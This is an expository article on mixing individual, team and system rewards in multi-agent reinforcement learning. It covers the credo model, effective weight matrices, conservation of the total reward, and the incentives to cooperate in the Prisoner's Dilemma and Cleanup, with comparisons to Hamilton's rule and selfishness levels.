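# Mixing individual, team and system rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

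## Learning agents, their rewards and the groups they belong to

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at once in a shared environment. An agent is a program that makes decisions, such as how to steer a warehouse robot, drive a car in traffic or play a character in a computer game. The agents try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favour the actions that have brought more reward, without being told which action is correct. A designer therefore shapes their behaviour largely by deciding what the reward measures.

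When there are several agents, the designer has to decide whose rewards each one should learn from. An agent can learn from its own reward, its team's reward, the whole population's reward, or a weighted sum of all three. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, proposed a general model of such sums and named an agent's set of weights its "credo". They define a team as a subset of agents that share some interest through their rewards, and teams need not compete with one another.

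### States, policies and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates it with robots that gather items on a grid. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where each robot is and which items remain. An agent observes the state, or only the part within its view, and chooses an action such as moving left or picking something up. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, called the raw reward here because it has not yet been shared or mixed.

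An agent learns to maximise the discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all its rewards from now on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends after any given step.

The formal setting for several agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and one reward function per agent. At each step all agents choose their actions at the same time, and these form the joint action **a**. The transition function T(s′ | s, **a**) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and agent i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, **a**, s′). Both functions take the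 joint action as input, so an agent's reward for a given action can depend on what the other agents do in the same step.

Because the reward functions are a separate part of the model, a designer can change them without changing the rest of the environment. This can have a large effect on behaviour. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) cites an experiment with the video game Pong in which two agents with strictly opposed rewards learned angled shots off the walls and had shorter rallies than agents under other reward schemes. Radke and colleagues also change only the rewards, replacing each agent's raw reward with a mixed one while keeping the same states, actions and transitions.

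### Learning alone and learning with central information

An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This part of the environment keeps changing. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, agent A always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, so agent B should learn to play paper. Once A adapts, paper is no longer the right answer, although the state B observes has not changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

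A single central learner that chooses every agent's action avoids the moving target problem, but the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. Albrecht and colleagues point out that three robots with six actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions at every step. A team of search-and-rescue robots may also lack a reliable link to a central controller. Many systems therefore centralise only the training. During training, a critic (a learned estimate of future reward, used to evaluate an agent's actions) may use all agents' observations, but the trained policies use only local observations.

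Radke and colleagues train each agent to maximise its own mixed reward from its own experience, so the learning is decentralised. However, some part of the system must collect the raw rewards of all a team's members to compute the team mean used in the mixed reward. Each agent therefore still receives information about the others' success through its reward.

### Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings

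The relation between the agents' reward functions determines the type of game. A game is fully cooperative if all agents have the same reward function, so that Rᵢ = Rⱼ for every pair. It is fully competitive if the rewards always add up to the same constant, as in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. All other games are mixed-motive. Drivers on a busy road, for example, all gain from avoiding collisions, but each also gains from getting through the junction first.

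Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. A designer can create one by accident. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the individual rewards in a multi-agent system often depend on one another in ways that produce unexpected group-level dilemmas, which decentralised learning agents struggle to resolve.

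### Two test environments

The simplest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, with b > c > 0. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. The first entry in each cell of the table is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
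|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| **Defect** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

With b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn nothing. But a player always gains 1 by switching from cooperating to defecting, getting 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

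Radke and colleagues have 25 agents play this game repeatedly in five fixed teams of five. In each episode, every agent meets a teammate with probability ν and otherwise meets an agent from another team. At ν = 0.2, the agent is equally likely to meet a member of any team. At ν = 0.06, each of the other teams is about four times as likely as the agent's own, and at ν = 0.5 the agent's own team is four times as likely as any other.

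Before choosing, the agent sees the counterpart's team number but not which member of that team it is facing, and it is not shown afterwards what the counterpart did. It therefore cannot use "tit-for-tat", the best-known way to sustain cooperation in the repeated game, which copies the other player's last move. An agent can at most learn to treat one team differently from another, so each member's conduct affects how outsiders learn to treat all of its teammates.

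In the second environment, Cleanup, agents move around a grid map with a river in one half and an apple orchard in the other. An agent earns +1 for each apple it collects by stepping on it. Waste accumulates in the river, and no apples grow while waste covers 40% or more of it. In the default settings, as waste falls from 40% to zero, the chance that an apple appears at a given spot in a given step rises linearly from zero to 5%. An agent can remove waste by firing a cleaning beam, but this earns no reward from the environment and takes time away from collecting apples.

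In Radke and colleagues' experiments, six agents play Cleanup in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a 15-by-15-cell window around itself, in which teammates appear in the same colour. An agent can take nine actions: four moves, staying put, two turns, firing the cleaning beam and firing a second beam that punishes other agents.

Both environments belong to a class of dilemmas with "active provision", in which cooperation requires an explicit sacrifice. Cleanup is harder to learn because no single action is labelled "cooperate". An agent has to discover, through many steps of movement and cleaning, that cleaning the river helps the apples grow. To succeed, the six agents must also divide the work, because the apples stop growing if everyone picks them and nobody collects any if everyone cleans. Cleanup therefore tests coordination as well as incentives.

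### Whose reward should each agent learn from?

With a single agent, the quantity it learns to maximise can also measure its success. With several agents, raising one agent's reward may lower another's, so Maisonhaute and colleagues argue that the designer has to judge the result at the level of the whole system. But even a designer who cares only about the population's mean raw reward may do better by training the agents to maximise a different quantity.

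The obvious choice is to train each agent on its own raw reward. An advantage is that an agent that picks an apple receives the reward for that apple and can connect the two. In a social dilemma, however, this rewards the wrong behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the other player does, and in Cleanup each agent gains by staying in the orchard while somebody else cleans.

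Similar problems arise in tasks that do not look like dilemmas. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources, with a small penalty for every step until the job is finished. If they share one reward, the best plan is to split the resources and finish quickly. If each has its own reward, an agent may gain by first collecting the resources nearest the other agent, even though the job then takes longer.

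One could instead train every agent on the mean raw reward of the whole population. This removes the conflict of interest, because an agent can then raise its own reward only by raising everyone's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each act of cooperation adds b − c to the total, so an agent that learns from the total or the mean has an incentive to cooperate.

Sharing a reward makes it harder for an agent to learn from it. In a six-agent game of Cleanup, each apple picked now brings every agent one sixth of a point, whatever that agent was doing at the time. Each agent has to work out which actions, by which agent, caused the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, agent A sees a resource and walks away from it at the same moment as agent B collects a different one. Both receive +1, and A's learning algorithm may strengthen the habit of walking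 away. As more agents share the reward, a smaller part of it depends on any one agent's actions.

Training everyone on the common mean also has a practical drawback, since it requires a designer who controls all the agents. Radke and colleagues note that there may be no such designer when different manufacturers build the agents or when some members of the group are human.

The common mean may still be a good choice in practice. In earlier studies of Cleanup that Radke and colleagues cite, agents obtained their highest rewards when they learned from the rewards of the entire group, and several studies used that arrangement as a baseline. How much the loss of information matters probably depends on the number of agents and on the task. But purely individual rewards fail because of the incentives they create, and the common mean fails because of the signal it gives the learner, so something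 in between could plausibly do better than either.

### Where the team-based answer came from

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, placed teams in this middle ground by having agents share rewards fully with their teammates and not at all with anyone else. They took the structure from a sub-field of organisational psychology that studies "multiteam systems", larger organisations made up of several teams that are not in zero-sum competition. They report that, in this research, belonging to a smaller group makes people's goals clearer and strengthens their sense of identity, though members may have to balance their personal goals against those of the team and the whole system. They also acknowledge that studies of human teams often conflict, including on how far team members need to be aligned. The psychology research therefore offered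 a structure worth trying with software agents but little evidence that it would work for them.

Early artificial intelligence models of teamwork include SharedPlans, developed by Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner in the late 1980s, which described how agents form joint plans, and Milind Tambe's STEAM (1997), which allowed sub-teams to carry out tasks within a larger system. In both models, teammates were assumed to have fully common interests. Later work with learning agents often built the same assumption into the rewards. In well-known experiments with hide-and-seek and capture the flag, for example, teammates shared the team's reward completely. In social dilemmas, researchers shared rewards between two agents, within a subset of agents or across an entire population.

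The 2022 model of teams still linked teammates in this way. Credo loosens this link by giving each agent a self weight ψ, a team weight φ and a system weight ω, which sum to 1. An agent with weights ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ learns only from its own raw reward, one with ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ only from its team's mean reward, and one with ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ only from the mean reward of the whole population. The designer can also choose any combination in between.

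## How the mixed reward is put together

### The credo formula

At every step the environment pays agent i a raw reward Rᵢ. In the model of Radke and colleagues, the agent learns from the following mixed reward instead:

Mᵢ = ψᵢRᵢ + Σ φᵢ(T) R̄(T) + ωᵢR̄

The first term is the agent's own raw reward multiplied by the self weight, and the last is the population's mean raw reward, R̄, multiplied by the system weight. The middle term is a sum over all the teams T that the agent belongs to, with each team's mean raw reward R̄(T) multiplied by its team weight φᵢ(T). All the agent's team weights count towards the total of 1.

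An agent belongs to both its own team and the population, so its raw reward appears in all three terms. Suppose six Cleanup agents in three teams of two all have the credo ⟨0.2, 0.6, 0.2⟩, and one of them picks an apple worth 1 while the others pick nothing. The picker receives 0.2 × 1 directly, 0.6 × 1/2 through its team and 0.2 × 1/6 through the system, for a total of 0.533. Its teammate receives 0.333, and each of the four agents on the other teams receives 0.033. The six agents' rewards add up to 1, the value of the apple.

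Mixing changes only the training signal, so the raw rewards can still be used to measure success. *Reinforcement Learning for Qualitative Group Behaviours Applied to Non-player Computer Game Characters* (Bradley, 2010) uses a similar arrangement for game characters and describes it as a filter between the environment and the agent. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test environments for agents with partly conflicting interests, also keeps the underlying payoffs fixed while the experimenter switches between private, team-mean and weighted rewards. The runs differ only in their reward scheme, so the schemes can be compared directly.

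### Overlapping teams and other functions

In all their experiments, Radke and colleagues put each agent in exactly one team, which reduces a credo to the three numbers ⟨ψ, φ, ω⟩. The general formula also covers overlapping teams. For example, agent A might belong to a pair {A, B} and a larger team {A, B, C, D}, with a weight of 0.4 on each team, a self weight of 0.2 and no system weight. B's raw reward reaches A through both teams, so its weight in A's mixed reward is 0.4/2 + 0.4/4 = 0.3. The rewards of C and D reach A only through the larger team, so each has a weight of 0.4/4 = 0.1. A's own reward has a weight of 0.2 + 0.4/2 + 0.4/4 = 0.5.

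The designer can also replace the mean with any other function of the members' rewards, most obviously the sum. In a team of five, the sum is five times the mean, so the team term becomes five times as large if the weights stay the same. *s³* (2026), which trains groups of language models to solve problems together, rejects the sum because a larger team would receive a larger reward simply for being larger. It also rejects the mean, which would reward each model for being right by itself and so encourage the models to work separately and then argue towards a consensus. Instead, the team succeeds if at least one member reaches the correct answer. A successful team loses up to a quarter of its reward depending on how much of its text allowance it has used, and a failed team receives zero.

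Bradley studied a balancing function that rewards equality among game characters who collect items. It returns the negative standard deviation of the amounts that different characters or groups have collected since the start of the episode. In one example, characters 1 and 2 form a group whose rewards are summed, and the balancing function compares this group with character 3. When character 2 picks up the first item, it receives 1 for the item, 1 from the group's sum, and −1 from the balancing function (−0.5 times a weight of 2), for a modified reward of 1. If the other characters still have nothing, a second item brings character 2 a reward of 0 and a third brings −1, so it has a reason to stop collecting before it gets too far ahead.

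A function of this kind complicates learning because the same action brings a different reward depending on what happened earlier in the episode. Bradley argues that characters can learn balanced behaviour only if they can observe how they are doing relative to the others. The mean does not depend on earlier events in this way. It is also linear, so each raw reward makes a fixed contribution to it, whatever the other rewards are. The rest of this section relies on that linearity.

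### Effective weights

Because the mean is linear, one can multiply out the credo formula and collect everything that each raw reward contributes. The result is a matrix with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row i and column j is the effective weight of agent j's raw reward in agent i's mixed reward. With one team per agent, m agents in the team and N in the population, a row contains only three different values:

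- the agent's own reward counts ψ + φ/m + ω/N;
- each teammate's reward counts φ/m + ω/N;
- each outsider's reward counts ω/N.

The table gives these values for six agents in three teams of two.

| Credo ⟨ψ, φ, ω⟩ | Own reward | Teammate's reward | Each outsider's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
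| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The effective weights can be far from the nominal ones. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) describes a population with the credo ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ as "80% cooperative and 20% selfish". But each agent's own reward makes up a third of its mixed reward, because a sixth of the system component is also its own. With ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, the self weight is still 0.2, but the agent's own reward makes up three fifths of the mixed reward.

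The self weight ψ is exactly how much more an agent's own reward counts than a teammate's, because subtracting the second line of the list from the first leaves ψ. Similarly, φ/m is how much more a teammate's reward counts than an outsider's.

Team size changes the effective weights even when the credo stays the same. If the six agents form two teams of three, ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ gives an agent's own reward a weight of 0.467 and each teammate's 0.267. If all six form a single team, the weights are 0.333 and 0.133, the same as with ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, because the team is now the whole system.

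This matters when comparing the two test environments, because the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments have 25 agents in teams of five. There, ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ gives an agent's own reward a weight of 0.36, against 0.6 in Cleanup. Keeping the weight at 0.6 in a team of five would require ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩. With ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, an agent's own reward counts 2.5 times as much as any other agent's in Cleanup and 7.25 times as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same credo therefore gives agents rather different incentives in the two environments, so results at matching credos are not strictly comparable.

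### When the total reward is conserved

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, because each agent's weights do. Each column contains the weights that all the agents place on one agent's raw reward, so the column's sum determines how much that reward contributes to the total mixed reward. The mixed rewards are guaranteed to add up to the same total as the raw rewards from the environment only if every column also adds up to 1.

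If every agent has the same credo and belongs to exactly one team, the population's mean mixed reward always equals its mean raw reward. This is because a share ψ of each raw reward goes to the agent that earned it, a share φ is spread over its team, and a share ω is spread over the population. Radke and colleagues gave all agents the same credo in each experiment, so they could report the mean mixed reward as a measure of the population's success.

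When agents have different credos, their mixed rewards can add up to less or more than their raw rewards. Suppose a team has two agents, the first with the credo ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ and the second with ⟨1, 0, 0⟩. If their raw rewards are 10 and 0, the first receives the team mean of 5 and the second receives its own reward of 0, so the total falls from 10 to 5. If the raw rewards are 0 and 10, the first still receives 5 but the second receives 10, so the total rises to 15. The mean mixed reward in such a population could therefore rise without any agent collecting more apples.

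For disjoint teams, the total reward is conserved if and only if all members of a team have the same self weight and every team has the same average system weight. One team could therefore put all its weight on individual rewards while another puts all its weight on the team reward. These conditions are not enough when teams overlap. For example, if A and B form one team, B and C form another, and each agent divides all its weight equally among its teams, a raw reward of 10 for B becomes 5 for each of the three agents, or 15 in total, while a raw reward of 10 for A becomes a total of only 7.5.

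In a simulation, rewards are numbers that a designer feeds to a learning algorithm, and the designer can create more of them at will. But if the rewards stand for money and the agents have different owners, somebody has to pay for any additional rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) criticise much earlier work because it often does not explain where the additional rewards come from. In their scheme, agents commit in advance to pay fixed proportions of their future rewards to one another, so one agent's gain from a transfer is another's loss. They consider both equal proportions for everyone and arbitrary transfers between any two agents.

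A credo that all agents share can be read in the same way. With ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ and six agents, each agent in effect keeps a third of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the other five. Agents with separate owners could agree to this split by contract, but no set of transfers could produce the 5 and 10 in the example above.

### The ratio form

Radke and Tilbury wanted agents to adjust their own credos during training, so they needed a formula that would work when teammates had different weights. They replaced the means with pools. Each agent keeps a share ψ of its raw reward, pays a share φ into its team's pool and pays a share ω into the system's pool. Each pool then pays out everything it has received, in proportion to the members' weights for that pool. With one team per agent, the mixed reward becomes

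Mᵢ = ψᵢRᵢ + (φᵢ / Σφⱼ) × ΣφⱼRⱼ + (ωᵢ / Σωⱼ) × Σωⱼ Rⱼ

where the sums in the second term run over agent i's team and those in the third over the whole population.

The total is now conserved because the shares that a pool's members take out add up to 1. If all agents have the same credo, the weights cancel and the result is the same as with the original formula. The next table compares the two formulas for a team of two agents with no system weight.

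| Credos of the two agents | Raw rewards | With means | With pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ and ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 10 and 0 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ and ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | 10 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ and ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | 0 and 10 | 5 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ and ⟨0.8, 0.2, 0⟩ | 10 and 0 | 6 and 1 | 8.4 and 1.6 |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ and ⟨0.8, 0.2, 0⟩ | 0 and 10 | 4 and 9 | 1.6 and 8.4 |

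The second and third rows show that the pools also change what a credo means. The first agent puts all its weight on the team, but its teammate contributes nothing to the pool. The first agent therefore gets back exactly what it contributed and learns from the same signal as a fully self-focused agent. With means instead of pools, it would have gained from its teammate's success regardless of the teammate's credo.

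In general, when rewards are pooled, the weight of agent j's reward in agent i's mixed reward is φᵢφⱼ/Σφ through the team plus ωᵢωⱼ/Σω through the system. An agent's effective weights therefore depend on its teammates' credos as well as its own. The expression is symmetric in i and j, so any two agents give each other's rewards equal weight. In the last two rows of the table, both agents weight the other's reward at 0.16, although one has a team weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. This symmetry may be reasonable if sharing is meant to be mutual, but the pools cannot represent an agent that gives weight to a teammate's reward while the teammate gives none in return.

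The ratio form is undefined when every agent in a pool has a weight of zero for that pool, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This can happen with ordinary credos. For example, it happens in the team pool when every agent has ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩. Since the pool is then empty, the natural solution is to set the term to zero, which also preserves the total.

### Simpler and more general mixtures

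Many schemes leave out teams and use a single coefficient to balance individual and shared reward. *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a ride-hailing platform. Each passenger request is an agent that decides every few seconds whether to enter the matching pool or wait in case a closer driver becomes available. A matched request earns a fixed benefit minus the pick-up time. Its final reward is ρ times this individual reward plus 1 − ρ times the average over all requests, which corresponds to the credo ⟨ρ, 0, 1 − ρ⟩.

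The average is known only at the end of the simulated period, after many requests have left the system, so Ke and colleagues add it retrospectively to each request's last step. They can do this because the agents need the reward only to learn, not to choose actions. With this method, a request can receive credit or blame for matches made after it left. With thousands of requests, an agent's own share of the average is negligible, so here the nominal weight ρ is almost exactly the effective weight.

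Making the weights add up to 1 is convenient but not required. Some of the reinforcement-learning methods that *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses as baselines for training language-model agents add a team reward and a local reward, each with a weight of 1. Dividing the sum by 2 would give an equal mixture. Multiplying an agent's whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best for it, but it does change the size of the numbers in the learning algorithm, which can affect training. Coopetition-Gym v1 also gives each agent's own payoff a weight of 1, then adds the other agents' payoffs, each with its own weight. A platform and the developers who build on it, for example, would have high weights for each other because their fortunes are closely linked.

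The most general linear mixture lets the designer or the agents set every entry of the matrix separately. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) uses such a matrix but normalises it differently from credo. In credo, the weights that make up one agent's mixed reward add up to 1, whereas in D3C each agent decides how to divide its own reward (in the paper, its loss) among all the agents, and these shares add up to 1. The total is therefore conserved, but what an agent receives need not be a weighted average. In the paper's three-agent example, one agent receives 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of the second agent's and 0.5 of the third's, so its weights add up to 1.7. D3C also rules out negative entries, so that no agent acquires a direct incentive to harm another.

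A full matrix can express relationships that credo cannot, such as one agent's reward depending on that of a single agent outside its team, but it has more weights to set. For six agents, D3C has 30 free entries, while individual credos have 12 weights if each agent belongs to one team, and a credo shared by all agents has two. For 25 agents, the totals are 600, 50 and two. A compromise is to keep a few weights but let them differ between agents. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) does this using social value orientation, a measure from psychology, and notes that earlier studies had typically given all agents the same mixture.

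At the other extreme, every agent can receive the same weighted sum. Wang and Lawry (2026) define this aggregate common reward in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* as Σ wᵢRᵢ, where the weights are non-negative and not all zero. All rows of the matrix are then identical. The credo ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ is the special case in which every weight is 1/N. Unequal weights keep the game fully cooperative but make some agents' rewards count for more in the common goal.

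Wang and Lawry also prove that, for any fixed set of policies, the expected return from the common reward is the same weighted sum of the agents' expected raw returns. Their proof works backwards from the last step, where no reward remains to be earned, and moves the weights outside the sum at each earlier step. It relies only on linearity, so the same argument applies to each row of a credo matrix. If a teammate's reward has an effective weight of 0.4 at every step, the teammate's long-run return also has a weight of 0.4. This would not hold if the rewards were combined with a function such as the maximum, because the expected value of a maximum generally differs from the maximum of the expected values.

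Agents can share a reward without having equal influence over it. In Wang and Lawry's simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the first agent's number as their reward. The second agent's choice affects neither agent's reward.

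## What the weights give each agent reason to do

An agent has reason to take an action if the action raises its mixed reward. This is easy to work out in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating always lowers the agent's raw reward by c and raises its partner's by b. Whether cooperating raises the agent's mixed reward depends on how much weight each of these changes has in it.

### Pure team weight

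Radke and colleagues first did this calculation in their 2022 study of teams, where every agent in effect has the credo ⟨0, 1, 0⟩. They assume that an agent knows the probability ν of meeting a teammate but has to choose before it learns which team its partner is on. They also simplify the team reward by having two teammates who meet split their joint payoff equally, without counting the rest of the team's payoffs.

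With a teammate, cooperating adds b − c to the joint payoff, so the agent gains (b − c)/2. With an outsider, it simply loses c. Cooperation therefore pays on average if

ν(b − c)/2 − (1 − ν)c ≥ 0, or equivalently ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

The partner's choice cancels out, so if ν exceeds the threshold, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the best action whatever the others do.

With b = 5 and c = 1, at least a third of an agent's partners must be teammates for cooperation to be worthwhile. With c = 3, the share rises to three quarters. Radke and colleagues applied the condition to 30 agents that were equally likely to meet a member of any team, using six ways of dividing them into equal teams and benefits of 2, 5 and 10. Defection was the better choice in 13 of the 18 cases. By this analysis, sharing rewards fully among teammates often fails to make cooperation worthwhile when agents also meet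 many outsiders.

### Mixed weights and a slip in the algebra

In the credo paper, Radke and colleagues extend the condition to agents that also have self and system weights. They let the two partners split the system reward equally as well, and they give this result:

φ(ν − 2c/(b + c)) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

This is correct for pure weights but wrong for mixtures. The derivation in the paper's appendix first reaches an inequality that is equivalent to

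φ[ν(b + c)/2 − c] + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc.

The last steps then multiply the team term by 2/(b + c) and leave the other two terms unchanged. If the team weight is the only weight, this doesn't matter, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the term's sign. In a mixture, it changes the relative sizes of the terms. For example, with b = 5 and c = 1, the team term is a third of its correct size.

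With b = 5, c = 1, ν = 0.5 and ω = 0, the bracket in the consistent version is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so cooperation pays if 0.5φ ≥ ψ. Since φ = 1 − ψ, the break-even self weight is 1/3. In the printed version the bracket is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which gives a break-even self weight of 1/7. Radke and colleagues write that defection already pays in this environment when the self weight reaches 0.2, but in the consistent version cooperation still pays at that weight.

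The error in the printed formula can also understate the system weight needed for cooperation. At ν = 0.2 with no self weight, the team term favours defection, and offsetting it takes a system weight of at least 1/6, whereas the printed formula gives 1/16. The error doesn't affect the training results, because the agents learned from their rewards and not from the formula, but comparing their learned behaviour with the formula requires the corrected version.

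### The rewards used in training

Even the corrected condition describes a different reward from the one in the experiments. There, the team and system rewards are means over all n teammates and all N agents, so a single act of cooperation changes both components by much less. Using the effective weights, cooperating changes the agent's mixed reward by

- −ψc + φ(b − c)/n + ω(b − c)/N with a teammate;
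- −ψc − φc/n + ω(b − c)/N with an outsider.

The table gives the results for 25 agents in teams of five, with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Credo ⟨ψ, φ, ω⟩ | Cooperating with a teammate | Cooperating with an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | −1 | −1 |
| ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | +0.44 | −0.36 |
| ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ | −0.072 | −0.072 |
| ⟨0, 0.8, 0.2⟩ | +0.672 | −0.128 |

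With weights ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, cooperating brings the agent 1.4 if the two partners split the system reward, but loses it 0.072 if the system reward is the mean over 25 agents. The agent loses in the second case because it bears a fifth of the cost directly, through its self weight, and receives only a twenty-fifth of what the system gains, before the system weight is applied. With the same credo, cooperating would benefit the agent in a population of fewer than 16.

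The weights can also make an agent's best action depend on its partner. An agent with ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ does best to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders. Agents in the experiments can learn this policy because they see their partner's team number before they choose. The probability ν then determines how often an agent meets teammates and outsiders, but not which action is best with either. An agent that divides its weight between team and system has reason to cooperate with outsiders only if its system weight is at least 5/9. In the experiments, agents with a high team weight sometimes cooperated with outsiders anyway, which these one-round incentives cannot explain.

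In all of these cases, an agent has reason to cooperate if b/c is larger than the ratio of its effective weight on its own reward to its effective weight on its partner's. With ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ and 25 agents, this ratio is 7.25 and b/c is only 5, so the agent has no reason to cooperate.

### A comparison with Hamilton's rule

An agent that cannot tell its partners apart has to average over them. With pure team weight, the average change is ν(b − c)/n − (1 − ν)c/n, which is positive or zero when

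νb ≥ c.

This formula has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative if rb > c, where r is the degree of relatedness. Here the chance of meeting a teammate replaces relatedness. In the teams paper, Radke and colleagues suggest that cooperation among teammates may resemble kin selection, and the formula makes that comparison more exact. It is only an analogy, because the agents inherit nothing and learn from rewards within their own lifetimes.

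The threshold is also lower than the published one. With b = 5 and c = 1, it falls from 1/3 to 1/5, so an agent that meets members of five equal teams equally often is indifferent. The published calculation is stricter because it counts the full cost of helping an outsider against the agent, whereas a team mean divides both the cost and the gains among all the teammates. In the 18 cases with 30 agents, cooperation would raise the agent's reward or leave it unchanged in nine instead of five.

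### How much regard for others a game needs

The same reasoning can be turned around to ask how much weight on the common good a game requires. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. (Strictly, it is the lower limit of such values, which a few artificial games approach without reaching.)

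To find the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer start from the best outcome for the group and consider each deviation that would benefit the player making it. They divide the player's gain by the group's loss and call the result the deviation's "appeal factor". The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor. If several outcomes tie for best, they use the one whose largest appeal factor is lowest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner, a defector gains c and the pair loses b − c, so the level is c/(b − c), or 0.25 with b = 5 and c = 1.

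Apt and Schäfer also study a version with n players in which each cooperator loses c once and gives b to each of the others. Its selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls towards zero as the group grows. They conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute in larger groups. This is true of their game, but the size of the fall depends partly on the choice of measure, because α multiplies a total that grows with the number of players.

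They also show how to convert α into a weight on the population mean. In credo's notation, this weight is ω = αN/(1 + αN), and the remaining weight is on the agent's own reward. The next table applies this conversion to both versions of the game, again with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Number of agents | Cooperating helps one partner: α | System weight needed | Cooperating helps everyone else: α | System weight needed |
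|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.008 | 0.17 |

When cooperation helps only one partner, as in the experiments of Radke and colleagues, the required α stays the same but the required system weight rises steeply. When cooperation helps everyone, the required system weight falls, though never below 1/6. To choose a system weight, a designer therefore needs to know both the population size and how many agents benefit from each act.

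The selfishness level is infinite for some games, such as the tragedy of the commons, in which players overuse a shared resource. If players can vary their use smoothly, a very small increase above the best level barely harms the group but still brings the player a definite gain, so the appeal factor has no upper limit. Any remaining self-interest then moves the outcome at least slightly away from the optimum. An infinite selfishness level does not show whether the shortfall is slight or a collapse.

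### Sharing with the agents who matter

Willis and colleagues (2023) study reward transfers and ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep while still having reason to cooperate. Their test is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's because they require the best outcome to be dominant, while Apt and Schäfer require only that it be one possible equilibrium.

In the simplest scheme, every agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, as happens when all agents share a credo with only self and system weights. The largest s that resolves the dilemma is the symmetrical self-interest level. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who keeps s loses s by cooperating and receives 3(1 − s) from its partner's gain. Cooperating leaves the player no worse off when 3(1 − s) ≥ s, so the level is 3/4.

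With more than two players, the result depends on which players benefit from each other's cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare a three-player game in which a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally between the other two with one in which the players form a ring and each gives 3 to the next. If players share their rewards equally with the others, they can keep at most 3/5 of their own rewards in both games, and this limit falls towards zero as the number of players grows.

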